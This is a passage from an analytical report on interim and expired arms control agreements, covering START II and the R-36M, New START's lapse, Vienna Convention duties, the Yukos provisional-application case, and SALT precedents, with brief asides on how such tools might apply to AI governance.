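Even if START II had entered into force, the two governments might have disagreed over deactivation. Primakov wrote that Russia expected START III to be in force well before the 2003 deactivation deadline, and Albright replied only that the United States noted this position. The United States refused to start negotiating START III until Russia had ratified START II. They also had different views on how to deactivate the missiles. The Clinton administration preferred to remove the warheads, because this takes longer to reverse than most other methods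 and both satellites and START I inspectors could check it. Russia had said it would propose alternatives.

An unconditional pledge would have required Yeltsin to disarm the core of Russia's land-based force before the Duma had agreed to give it up, and it would have given deputies who already distrusted the treaty another reason to oppose it. A smaller step, such as deactivating the oldest missiles or a fixed share of them, might have been possible, but neither the 1994 statement nor the 1997 letters included one.

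### How many missiles were left

START I's data exchanges let us follow the R-36M for almost two decades. The 1990 to 1998 figures come from the Arms Control Association's 1997 table and its later *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The 2001, 2005 and 2009 figures come from the U.S. State Department's *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2001) and its fact sheets for January 2005 and January 2009, both titled *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The 2020 figure is an estimate from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Table 1 Nuclear Notebook Russian nuclear forces March 2020* (2020), and the 2025 figure comes from a later edition of that series.

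| Date | R-36M missiles | Warheads | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1990 | 308 | 3,080 | START I declaration |
| January 1997 | 186 | 1,860 | START I declaration |
| July 1998 | 180 | 1,800 | START I declaration |
| July 2001 | 166 | 1,660 | START I declaration |
| January 2005 | 110 | 1,100 | START I declaration |
| January 2009 | 104 | 1,040 | START I declaration |
| March 2020 | 46 | up to 460 | Outside estimate |
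| 2025 | 34 | up to 340 | Outside estimate |

The START I figures are treaty counts and may be higher than the number of missiles ready to launch. Each R-36M counted as ten warheads however many it carried, and each silo, even an empty one, counted as holding a missile until crews eliminated it.

Russia declared 110 R-36Ms on January 1, 2005, when START II's 1997 Protocol would have allowed 65, and 104 four years later, when the Protocol would have allowed none. Both numbers were well below START I's ceiling of 154, so by then Russia was retiring missiles faster than any treaty in force required.

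Although Russia was retiring R-36Ms, they remained central to its arsenal because it was retiring other weapons too. They accounted for 28% of its declared strategic warheads in July 2001 and 27% in January 2009, and for about two fifths of its missiles' total throw-weight in both years.

### What replaced START II

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 barely limited the R-36M. It committed each country to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads by December 31, 2012, and let each choose its own mix of weapons. According to Woolf, Russia had asked for limits, counting rules and elimination procedures like those in the START treaties. Bush had at first thought a handshake would be enough, and his administration refused Russia's terms because it wanted to keep its missiles, submarines and bombers, store the warheads it removed, and be able to put them back.

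The Moscow Treaty entered into force in June 2003, but its warhead limit did not apply until the last day of 2012, when the treaty was also due to expire. The United States and Russia relied on START I for inspections and data, but START I would expire three years before the Moscow Treaty.

Without START II's ban on land-based missiles with several warheads, Russia and the United States made different choices. Russia retired its older R-36Ms and extended the service life of the newer R-36M2s. In the first half of 2009 it withdrew nine more of the older version, the R-36MUTTKh, according to Russian strategic nuclear forces (2009), a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig. Test launches helped show that the ageing missiles still worked, and the site's index for *December 2009* lists a successful R-36M2 launch on 24 December. Around the same time, Russia was introducing the RS-24 Yars, a new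 mobile missile with multiple warheads, which START II would have prohibited.

The United States brought its land-based missile force close to what START II would have required, although nothing obliged it to do so. Under the treaty, it would have had to eliminate the Peacekeeper, a missile with ten warheads. The State Department still counted 50 Peacekeepers, with 500 warheads, in January 2005, but none by January 2009.

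The US Air Force took longer to reduce the Minuteman III to one warhead per missile. The 2009 declaration attributed 1,250 warheads to 550 missiles, counting 50 empty silos that had once held Peacekeepers. The Air Force finished the reduction in 2014, following a decision by the Obama administration. A later president could reverse that policy choice by putting stored warheads back on the missiles.

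START II's failure left both countries legally free to keep the multiple-warhead ICBMs it would have banned. The United States gave them up anyway because it no longer wanted them. Russia, with fewer submarines and much less money, still had good reasons to keep missiles that could carry ten warheads each.

### Fourteen months between treaties

START I was due to expire on December 5, 2009, fifteen years after it entered into force. The parties could have agreed to extend it for five years, but the United States and Russia decided to negotiate a replacement and did not finish in time. The negotiations were in their final phase when the treaty expired, as Norris and Kristensen (2010) noted a few weeks later in *Russian Nuclear Forces, 2010*.

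On December 4, Presidents Obama and Medvedev pledged in a joint statement to keep working together "in the spirit of the START Treaty" after it expired and to bring a new treaty into force as soon as possible. This political commitment set no numerical limits and did not continue the inspections, so on-site checks stopped when START I expired.

In the 14 months between START I and New START, the two governments mainly lost information about each other's forces. The gap had little visible effect on the number of weapons. Russia declared 521 deployed missiles and bombers in February 2011, fewer than it had before START I expired. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* attributed the fall partly to the retirement of old missiles, including R-36Ms. Different counting rules also explained part of it.

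START I's ceiling of 154 heavy missiles and its ban on new types of heavy ICBM both ended when the treaty expired in December 2009, and no later treaty restored them. Russia was already far below the ceiling, so its end made no immediate difference. The end of the ban mattered more, because Russia went on to develop a new heavy missile.

### New START

Obama and Medvedev signed New START on April 8, 2010. Part Eight of its Protocol listed provisions that applied provisionally from that date. These were mostly administrative preparations so that the two governments could begin carrying out the treaty promptly. They did not include the weapons limits or the inspections, which could not take effect before the treaty entered into force on February 5, 2011, so provisional application did not shorten the period without inspectors.

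New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had no separate limit on heavy missiles and allowed ICBMs with multiple warheads. Russia's first declaration listed 1,537 warheads and 521 missiles and bombers, already below both caps. The treaty would have stopped Russia from adding many weapons but did not force it to retire any R-36Ms.

The public also learned less than before. The two governments still exchanged detailed data privately, but the published Russian figures no longer broke down missiles by type, so the R-36M numbers in the table change from declarations to outside estimates after 2009.

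New START ended in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, although Moscow said it would keep to the limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and later that year it stopped providing some of its own data in response. The limits therefore stayed in place for the treaty's last three years without much of the system for checking them.

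In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing the central limits for one year, provided the United States did the same. President Trump told reporters it sounded like a good idea but never formally accepted. When the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead. A few days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Duma that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Either government can abandon such a commitment without notice, and neither can send inspectors to check the other's compliance.

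No treaty in force now limits the number of R-36Ms or their warheads. The 1988 agreement on launch notifications has no expiry date, and a country must give 12 months' notice to leave. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep sending those notifications. Beyond that, the main constraints on the R-36M are its age and the loss of its Ukrainian factory.

### Sarmat

Russia is trying to replace the last R-36M2s with the RS-28 Sarmat, another heavy silo-based missile that can carry multiple warheads. START I would have banned the Sarmat as a new heavy type, and START II would have banned it both because it is heavy and because it can carry multiple warheads.

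The Sarmat programme has gone badly, with two successful flight tests, in 2022 and May 2026, and several failures, according to the Newsweek article *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026). After the second success, Putin said Russia would deploy Sarmat by the end of 2026, according to the Japanese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency (Sputnik 日本, 2026). His promise deserves some caution, because the head of Russia's space agency had announced in September 2023 that the missile was already on combat duty.

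There is now some independent evidence that deployment has begun. Shoaib describes an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, of a satellite image taken on June 6, 2026. The image shows a silo at Uzhur in Siberia, the base of the 62nd Missile Division. A vehicle used to lower missile sections into silos is parked beside the silo, and its platform is raised and empty. The image also shows what look like a protective cover from a missile section and a crane of a kind that Russian crews have used to install payloads nearby.

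The IISS concluded that crews may have loaded a Sarmat and perhaps its warheads. The image does not show the missile, and it covers one silo on one day. Crews might instead have been practising, or fitting a missile without warheads. Even if the IISS is right, one loaded silo would replace only a small part of a force of about 34 missiles.

### What START II would have changed

If Russia had carried out START II on the 1997 timetable, it would have destroyed its last R-36M by the end of 2007. START I required it only to cut them to 154 and let it keep those for as long as they worked. Eighteen years after the START II deadline, Russia still had an estimated 34, and START I's ceiling on them had ended long before.

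START II would probably not have prevented Sarmat, however. Article VI kept START II in force only "so long as the START Treaty remains in force", so its ban on heavy missiles would have expired in December 2009 unless the parties had extended START I. To address this, Clinton and Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki that START III should resolve the issues preventing both START treaties from being made unlimited in duration, but the START III negotiations never produced a treaty. With START II in force, both governments would have had more reason to extend START I in 2009, though Russia might already have left START II over missile defence by then.

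A ban that ended in 2009 would have had a lasting effect if Russia had destroyed its R-36Ms first. Russia could not have rebuilt them without the Ukrainian factory, so it would have had to wait for a new missile. Sarmat's first successful flight came more than 12 years after START I expired. If Sarmat's development had taken just as long, Russia would have had no heavy missile in service from the end of 2007 until at least 2026.

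## What can bind states before a treaty is in force?

START II imposed two legal duties on Russia and the United States even though it never entered into force. They agreed to apply its ban on transferring heavy missiles from the day they signed, and signing also created a general duty not to undermine the treaty. While waiting for it to enter into force, the two governments could have made other agreements or promises, binding or not. What each of these tools can do depends on how it takes effect, how a government can withdraw from it and whether a legislature must approve it.

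### The duty that comes with a signature

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not "defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty (quoted in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has consented to be bound has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided this is not "unduly delayed".

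That time limit never applied to START II, because the United States and Russia never exchanged instruments of ratification. Both remained signatories. A signatory's duty has no time limit, and under START II it lasted almost nine and a half years.

The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but not ratified it. It does accept much of the text as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Russia is a party to the convention because the Soviet Union joined in 1986.

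The word "defeat" in Article 18 sets a high bar. A country that signs a treaty to return a painting and then burns the painting has defeated the treaty, because ratification can no longer achieve anything. Most conduct that goes against the spirit of a treaty falls far short of that. Article 18 forbids certain acts but doesn't require a state to start carrying out the treaty.

Keeping the existing R-36Ms was therefore not a breach. START II allowed Russia to have some of them until the final deadline, and leaving a missile in its silo did not make it harder to cut up later.

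Building new missiles is a harder case. START I mostly limited launchers, so it would not necessarily have stopped Russia from making more missiles of the existing type for silos it was allowed to keep. Under a narrow reading of Article 18, this would also have been lawful, as long as Russia could still destroy every missile on time. But some lawyers look at intent, and the legal scholar Jan Klabbers argued in 2001 for asking whether a state's conduct shows a manifest intent to undermine the treaty. A few replacements for worn-out missiles probably would not show that intent, but a large production run probably would, because a government that meant to destroy its heavy missiles within a few years would have little reason to build dozens more. The question stayed hypothetical because the factory was in Ukraine, and no court was likely to hear such a case anyway.

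The Russian foreign ministry's statement of June 14, 2002 ended Russia's duty under Article 18. Under that article, a state only has to make its intention clear, without a notice period or reasons. The United States had used the same method a month earlier, when it told the United Nations that it would not join the treaty establishing the International Criminal Court and had no legal obligations from its signature. From June 2002, only START I, which banned new heavy types, still prohibited a new Russian heavy missile.

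Article 18 works best against irreversible acts. If states signed a treaty restricting the release of powerful open-weight models, a signatory might well defeat the treaty's purpose by publishing such a model the next week, but would not do so by continuing to run an existing online service.

### Applying a treaty early

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Because the article is short, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spent several years working out what it means in practice. The Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) is not binding, but it is the most authoritative account of the subject. The UN General Assembly (2021) took note of the guide that December and brought it to governments' attention.

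States usually agree to provisional application in the treaty itself, but they can also use a separate treaty, an exchange of letters or a decision at a conference. They can start applying the treaty very quickly, because provisional application can begin at signature or on any other date they choose. Britain and the European Union signed their trade agreement on December 30, 2020, and began applying it provisionally two days later.

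A single state can also offer to apply a treaty early, but according to the Commission the others must expressly accept the offer. Practice is looser. When Syria declared that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, neither the other parties nor the organisation that oversees the convention objected, although the convention has no clause allowing provisional application.

Provisional application creates a binding obligation unless the states agree otherwise, and a state that breaches it is responsible under international law as it would be for breaching a treaty in force. States can limit the obligation to the provisions they need most urgently. For example, the Arms Trade Treaty let governments apply its rules on weapons exports before it took effect. The Commission also notes that early application can let a treaty's monitoring bodies start work. The parties to START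 II and New START used provisional application much more cautiously, for a transfer ban and for administrative preparations.

A state can end provisional application much more easily than it can leave a treaty in force. It need only notify the other states that it does not intend to become a party. It may also stop for other reasons, such as a serious breach by another state, and still plan to join later. The Commission considered a standard notice period but decided against it, so termination can take effect as soon as the notice arrives, unless the states have agreed on a delay. Russia's 2002 statement probably ended START II's transfer ban in this way.

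Ending provisional application does not cancel existing liabilities. If a state breaks a rule in March and gives notice in April, it is still responsible for the breach.

A state that has agreed to apply a treaty provisionally cannot use its own laws as an excuse for failing to do so. It can claim that its consent was invalid only if the government broke a fundamental domestic rule about who may give that consent, and the breach would have been obvious to any other state acting in good faith. States can, however, write domestic limits into the agreement. The free trade agreements of Norway, Switzerland and their partners in the European Free Trade Association, for example, allow provisional application only where a country's constitutional or legal requirements permit it. Such clauses protect legislatures, but they can leave the other parties unsure what they have been promised.

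### Yukos: a $50 billion dispute over an unratified treaty

Article 45 of the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment and trade in energy, is a clause of this kind. *The Yukos Interim Awards on Jurisdiction and Admissibility Confirms Provisional Application* (Giorgetti, 2010) reproduces it. Each signatory agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally as far as this was "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". Signatories could opt out by making a declaration when they signed, as Norway, Iceland and Australia did. Russia signed in December 1994 without making a declaration. Its government submitted the treaty to parliament in August 1996, but Russia never ratified it.

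Between 2003 and 2006, Russian authorities sent the oil company Yukos tax demands of more than $24 billion, according to the English High Court's judgment in *Hulley v Russia* (2026). Yukos could not pay. Its main production business was auctioned and soon belonged to the state-owned company Rosneft, and Yukos was bankrupt by August 2006. By then, three companies from Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which together held about 61% of the shares, had brought arbitration claims under the treaty, accusing Russia of expropriating their investment.

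Russia replied that it had never agreed to arbitrate, because the treaty's arbitration clause was inconsistent with Russian law. The outcome depended largely on what "inconsistent" meant, and three sets of judges gave three different answers:

- The arbitrators asked in 2009 whether Russian law allowed provisional application in general. It did, and Russia was applying 45 treaties that way at the time, so they concluded that the whole Energy Charter Treaty applied.
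- The District Court of The Hague asked in 2016 whether Russian law itself provided a basis for this kind of arbitration. It found none and set the awards aside.
- The Hague Court of Appeal asked in 2020 whether Russian law excluded particular kinds of treaty provision from provisional application. It found no such rule and reinstated the awards.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) thought the appeal court's reading was probably right but did not need to settle the point. It held that "not inconsistent" means only that the treaty must not conflict with national law. National law does not have to contain a matching rule, because if it had to, provisional application would give investors nothing they did not already have.

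In July 2014 the arbitrators ordered Russia to pay the three companies just over $50 billion, after deducting 25% because Yukos had contributed to its own losses through tax fraud. Russia later argued that the shareholders had committed fraud in the arbitration, and lost its last Dutch appeal on October 17, 2025. With interest, it owed more than $65 billion by then, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025).

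The shareholders are still trying to collect. In March 2026 the High Court in London rejected Russia's objections to enforcing the awards, except for about $50 million in legal costs, according to BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026). When Russia appealed, the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to Law360's *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*. The shareholders have also brought an enforcement case in Washington.

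In August 2009, Russia gave notice that it would not join the Energy Charter Treaty, and its provisional application ended 60 days later. This was too late to affect Yukos. Article 45 also protects investments made in Russia before then for another 20 years, until October 2029.

The Yukos case is good evidence that provisional duties are legally binding, but much weaker evidence that governments will comply with them, since Russia has fought the claims for two decades. The case got as far as it did because private investors could take Russia to arbitration and then ask courts in other countries to enforce the result. Arms treaties rarely give anyone that right. If Russia had broken START II's transfer ban, the United States could have protested, retaliated or given up on the treaty, but it could not have asked a foreign court to make Russia pay compensation.

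### Executive agreements, political commitments and parallel statements

Governments can also make a separate agreement that needs no ratification. Under international law, any binding written agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title. In American law, only agreements that go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote are called treaties, and the rest are called executive agreements. Congress approves some of these by ordinary majorities in both houses. The president makes others alone, under constitutional powers or authority Congress has already given.

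An executive agreement can enter into force on signature, as the 1988 agreement on notice of missile launches did. An executive agreement's terms determine how a party can leave. If they require long notice, as the 1988 agreement's do, leaving is harder than it is for a state that is only applying a treaty provisionally.

A political commitment can be as detailed as a treaty without being legally binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran ran to well over 100 pages and set precise limits on centrifuges and uranium, which international inspectors checked. The Obama administration described it as a set of political commitments and did not submit it to the Senate. President Trump withdrew in 2018 without needing anyone's consent. Inspectors can verify compliance with a nonbinding commitment, but verification can't stop a government from withdrawing.

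Governments can make parallel unilateral statements without agreeing on a text. In September 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and from its ships, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps eight days later. Because they negotiated nothing, they could act within days, but they also had no agreed definitions or inspections. Outsiders have never been able to confirm how fully Russia carried out its part.

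Statements like these are normally political, but a government can bind itself without meaning to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France's public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding, because the court found that France had made them publicly and with the intention of being bound. A government that wants to keep a promise political is therefore safer saying so or making the promise conditional. Russia's assurance in February 2026, for example, was that it would stay within New START's limits as long as the United States did.

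### When American law requires Congress

A US statute, 22 USC 2573, restricts the use of executive agreements for arms control. As published in govinfo's *Policy formulation*, it provides that no action under any act of Congress may oblige the country to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner" except through a treaty or further legislation. Until 1994 the rule covered any limit on forces or armaments, whether or not it was militarily significant. The older wording appears in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021).

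The older version was in force when Bush and Yeltsin signed START II, and it may help explain why they applied so little of the treaty early. The transfer ban did not affect American forces, but an early cut in American warheads would have needed approval from Congress. Congress can give such approval fairly quickly. In 1972 it passed a joint resolution approving the five-year interim agreement that set the first US-Soviet limits on missile launchers, about four months after President Nixon signed the agreement.

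The statute probably would not cover limits on privately owned AI models in most cases. A company's chatbot or coding assistant is not an armament in the ordinary sense, and "of the United States", the phrase that follows in the text, most naturally refers to the country's own military forces and weapons. An agreement that made companies test new models or report their training compute would be hard to describe as a limit on either.

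A general cap on capability or training compute is a less clear case. If the armed forces relied on commercial frontier models for intelligence analysis or weapons, a cap on those models could significantly limit American military power. Negotiators could exempt military systems, but a bank and an air force may use the same model, so inspectors might struggle to tell which copies were exempt.

The restriction applies only to action under an act of Congress, so a president could try to avoid it by claiming to act on constitutional authority alone, although Congress would probably object. It also applies only to actions that "obligate" the country, which excludes political commitments.

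Even where the statute does not apply, signing an executive agreement would not by itself give a president the power to make an AI company delay a model or admit inspectors. The government would still need a basis in domestic law. Without one, the United States could be bound internationally to do something its officials could not enforce at home. An interim agreement on AI may therefore need legislation even if it has nothing to do with armaments.

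### Russian and Chinese rules

Russia's 1995 law on treaties requires ratification for agreements on disarmament and arms control, but Article 23 lets the government apply a treaty provisionally before ratification. If the treaty needs ratification, the government must submit it to the Duma within six months. According to the Dutch judgments in the Yukos case, provisionally applied provisions may depart from existing federal laws, and Russia's Constitutional Court accepts this. Provisional application continues until Russia tells the other parties that it will not join the treaty.

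The six-month deadline had little effect. The Energy Charter Treaty reached the Duma 20 months after Russia signed it, and the Hague Court of Appeal held that the delay did not change Russia's obligations.

China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, the power to ratify treaties and important agreements. A 1990 law lists what must go to the committee, including political treaties and agreements that conflict with Chinese statutes. That law has no article on provisional application, so it does not settle how far the government could apply a treaty before the committee votes. More detailed government regulations took effect in 2023, but they rank below the constitution and the 1990 law. Other countries would be wise to ask the Chinese government to confirm that the right body had approved any provisional duties, especially if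 those duties required changes to Chinese law.

### Do interim duties bypass legislatures?

If ministers can make a treaty's duties binding at signature, the legislature may later vote on duties that are already in effect. By then, companies will have adjusted and other countries will be relying on the arrangement, so rejecting it would be more disruptive. American senators with enough votes to block a treaty cannot easily stop the president from continuing to carry out its duties.

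The Yukos case supports this objection. Russia was provisionally bound by the Energy Charter Treaty for almost 15 years, though its parliament never approved it, and ended up owing more than $50 billion. In the Dutch courts, Russia argued that this violated the separation of powers. The judges disagreed, partly because Russian law allowed provisional application. Someone who cares about parliamentary control could accept their reading of the law and still dislike the result.

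Supporters of interim duties reply that these can be narrow, temporary and authorised by a legislature in advance. The International Law Commission says that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". A duty to share test results for 18 months limits a legislature much less than an open-ended promise to protect every foreign investment in the energy sector. Legislatures already tolerate some interim duties without a vote, since the duty under Article 18 arises at signature.

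The reply is convincing only if the limits are written into the agreement. Article 45 had no end date, and Russia's six-month rule had no penalty. An expiry date is particularly useful because in most countries only the government can send the notice that ends provisional application, so a legislature that dislikes the arrangement would otherwise have to persuade the ministers who agreed to it. If the duties expire unless the legislature renews them, the government needs the legislature's approval to continue them.

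Advance authorisation takes time, which interim measures are meant to save. A legislature can reduce the delay by passing a general law during negotiations, setting out which duties the government may accept and for how long. Legislators would be voting before they had seen the final text, so they would probably keep the permission narrow.

| Tool | How soon it can start | Legal force | How a state leaves | Legislative consent |
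|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18 duty | At signature | Binding, but forbids only acts that would defeat the treaty | By making clear that it will not join | Not needed |
| Provisional application | At signature or on an agreed date | Binding for the provisions it covers | By notice, with immediate effect unless the states agreed otherwise; past liabilities remain | Depends on domestic law |
| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Usually after some months | Binding | As the agreement provides | Majorities in both houses |
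| Executive agreement made by the president alone | At signature | Binding | As the agreement provides | Not needed, but US law restricts its use for arms limits |
| Political commitment | At once | None | At any time | Not usually needed |
| Parallel unilateral statements | At once | Usually none, unless a government shows that it intends to be bound | Usually at any time | Not usually needed |

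## How have other agreements worked while pending or after they expired?

Governments have sometimes kept to agreements for years or even decades while they were not in force. The United States and the Soviet Union observed one expired arms agreement for more than eight years, and a trade treaty that never formally entered into force governed much of world commerce for 47 years. Other arrangements collapsed, or lasted only until complying became a burden.

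### The SALT I Interim Agreement

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on May 26, 1972, together with the ABM Treaty. It barred both sides from starting to build fixed ICBM launchers after July 1, 1972, according to the text in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021). The United States then had 1,054, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618, including some under construction. The agreement also capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and each side could build up to its cap only by scrapping older launchers.

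The agreement banned converting light-missile silos into heavy-missile silos but allowed modernisation. The Soviet Union could therefore put the new R-36M into silos built for an older heavy missile, the SS-9, but could not add heavy silos. The freeze left it with 308 heavy silos, and it still had that number when it signed START I in 1991.

The two governments observed the Interim Agreement both before and after it was legally in force. Before the signing, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, proposed that both sides keep to its terms from the day of signature. The Americans accepted and specified that neither side would do anything the agreement would prohibit once it took effect. This commitment would end if either government gave notice that it did not intend to go ahead with the agreement. The commitment covered the four months until the agreement entered into force on October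 3, 1972.

The Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* concluded that the standstill did not violate the American statute on arms limits and that the president could tell agencies to respect the limits while Congress considered them.

The Interim Agreement's five-year term ended on October 3, 1977, before negotiators had finished its replacement. In late September, each government separately announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the agreement while talks continued, provided the other showed the same restraint. Neither government set an end date.

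Each side kept monitoring the other with satellites and other "national technical means", the treaty term for intelligence systems that work from outside the monitored country's territory. The Standing Consultative Commission, a US-Soviet body that discussed compliance in private, also kept working. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records testimony that in August 1979, almost two years after the agreement expired, the two delegations were still exchanging the notifications it required. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told senators that confidentiality had made the discussions unusually candid.

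The commission could continue because the ABM Treaty, which created it, had no expiry date. If the negotiators had set up a separate body under the Interim Agreement, its mandate would have ended with the limits in 1977.

### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the replacement, SALT II, in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It capped each side's total number of missile launchers and bombers, and the cap would fall to 2,250 in 1981. Within that total, each side could have a combined 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, and at most 820 could be ICBM launchers. Each country could introduce one new type of ICBM. The Soviet Union kept its 308 heavy missile launchers.

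After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside, and the Senate never voted on it. In 1980 he said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Ronald Reagan disliked the treaty but promised in 1982 not to undercut it if Moscow showed equal restraint.

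These promises kept the ceilings roughly in place but did not produce the reductions. The Soviet Union would have had to remove about 270 launchers and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*. It dismantled old weapons as it deployed new ones, but its total was about 2,500 in both 1979 and 1990. American forces were already below 2,250, so Reagan could have obtained a one-sided Soviet cut by ratifying the treaty, as The New Republic's *Why to Comply* pointed out.

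The two governments argued about compliance almost from the start. The United States said that the SS-25, a mobile missile, was a prohibited second new type of ICBM. The Soviet Union called it a permitted upgrade of an older missile. The United States also complained that the Soviet Union encrypted nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, which made the limits on new types hard to check. The commission discussed these disputes but had no power to settle them.

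In June 1985 Reagan decided to dismantle the missile submarine Sam Rayburn to keep the United States within SALT II as a new submarine entered service. He described this as going "the extra mile" and giving Moscow time to correct its violations. The treaty would have expired at the end of that year even if the Senate had approved it. On May 27, 1986, he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on the SALT limits, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1986). The decision also ended American observance of the 1972 Interim Agreement, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*.

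The United States exceeded a SALT II limit on November 28, 1986, when its 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles arrived at a base in Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that Les Aspin, then chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, called this "a very bad decision" meant to please the right wing. Moscow said in December that it would keep to the limits for the time being.

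Reagan gave Soviet violations as his main reason for ending compliance, but he also thought the treaty was fundamentally flawed. By late 1986, he could add cruise missile bombers within its limits only by scrapping other weapons. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered. The violations gave him grounds to stop, but he had been reporting them to Congress since January 1984 and stopped only in the year when complying would have constrained an American programme.

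### Unilateral steps in 1985 and 1991

A government can also act first and hope that others follow. In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from August 6 until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. The United States kept testing. Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The moratorium is one of three case studies in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute.

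The reductions that George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev announced in the autumn of 1991 went much better. Bush said the United States would dismantle more than 3,000 warheads for artillery, short-range missiles and other non-strategic weapons. Gorbachev promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, land mines and warheads for short-range missiles, and to take nuclear weapons off surface ships and some submarines. According to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018), the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large reduction in its history.

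The two presidents shared an unusually urgent interest in keeping Soviet nuclear weapons under central control, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and the weapons were spread across its republics. Many of the American weapons had also lost their purpose when Soviet forces began leaving Central Europe. According to Sokov and Potter in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, saving money mattered even more to Moscow than to Washington.

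Bush and Gorbachev also took bombers and some long-range missiles off alert, including American missiles due for elimination once START I entered into force. Bunn and Rhinelander (1997), in *The Duma-Senate Logjam on Arms Control*, asked why Clinton and Yeltsin could not deactivate the START II missiles in the same way, without waiting for the Duma. They probably could have done so legally, but it would have been harder politically, because the American missiles that Bush took off alert were old and already due for scrapping, whereas the R-36M was the core of Russia's land-based force.

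There was no agreed way to check the 1991 promises. Bunn and Rhinelander reported that American intelligence was confident that the Soviet warheads abroad had returned to Russia, but did not know how many Russia had then dismantled. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, said that Russia had made "far less progress" than the United States and probably had about ten times as many non-strategic warheads.

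Gorbachev's response to Bush had proposed a binding, verifiable treaty on the same weapons, but the United States was not ready to negotiate one, Sokov and Potter write, and the Soviet Union soon ceased to exist. The 1991 promises never formally ended, but they have eroded. In June 2023, Vladimir Putin said that Russia had moved its first tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus.

### The nuclear test ban

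The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It will enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Negotiators chose countries that took part in the final talks and had nuclear reactors, so that the ban could not start without any state likely to be able to build a bomb. The rule also gave each of the 44 a veto. Nine are missing:

- India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.
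- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified.
- Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The signatories began building the system to monitor the ban without waiting for these countries. In November 1996 they set up a preparatory commission in Vienna, funded by their annual contributions. It has built about 300 of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Seismic stations pick up vibrations from underground explosions, underwater microphones detect explosions at sea, and infrasound sensors pick up very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. A data centre in Vienna collects the measurements and sends them to the signatories.

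The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. It also supplies data for tsunami warnings, which gives governments another reason to fund it. But the commission cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test until the treaty is in force.

The test ban itself does not apply provisionally. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had each stopped test explosions by the end of July 1996, and they rely mostly on national moratoriums. Bunn and Rhinelander suggested in 1997 that the five make a joint political commitment not to test until the treaty entered into force. In 2016 the five came close to doing so when they jointly declared that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That brought testing within signatories' duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention.

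Putin said that Russia was withdrawing its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty to match the US position. Russia remained a signatory, promised to keep operating the monitoring stations on its territory, and said it would test only if the United States did. *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (Bondarev, 2026) says the withdrawal looks like "the final nail in the coffin" of disarmament. That seems too strong for the test ban, since the monitoring network kept running.

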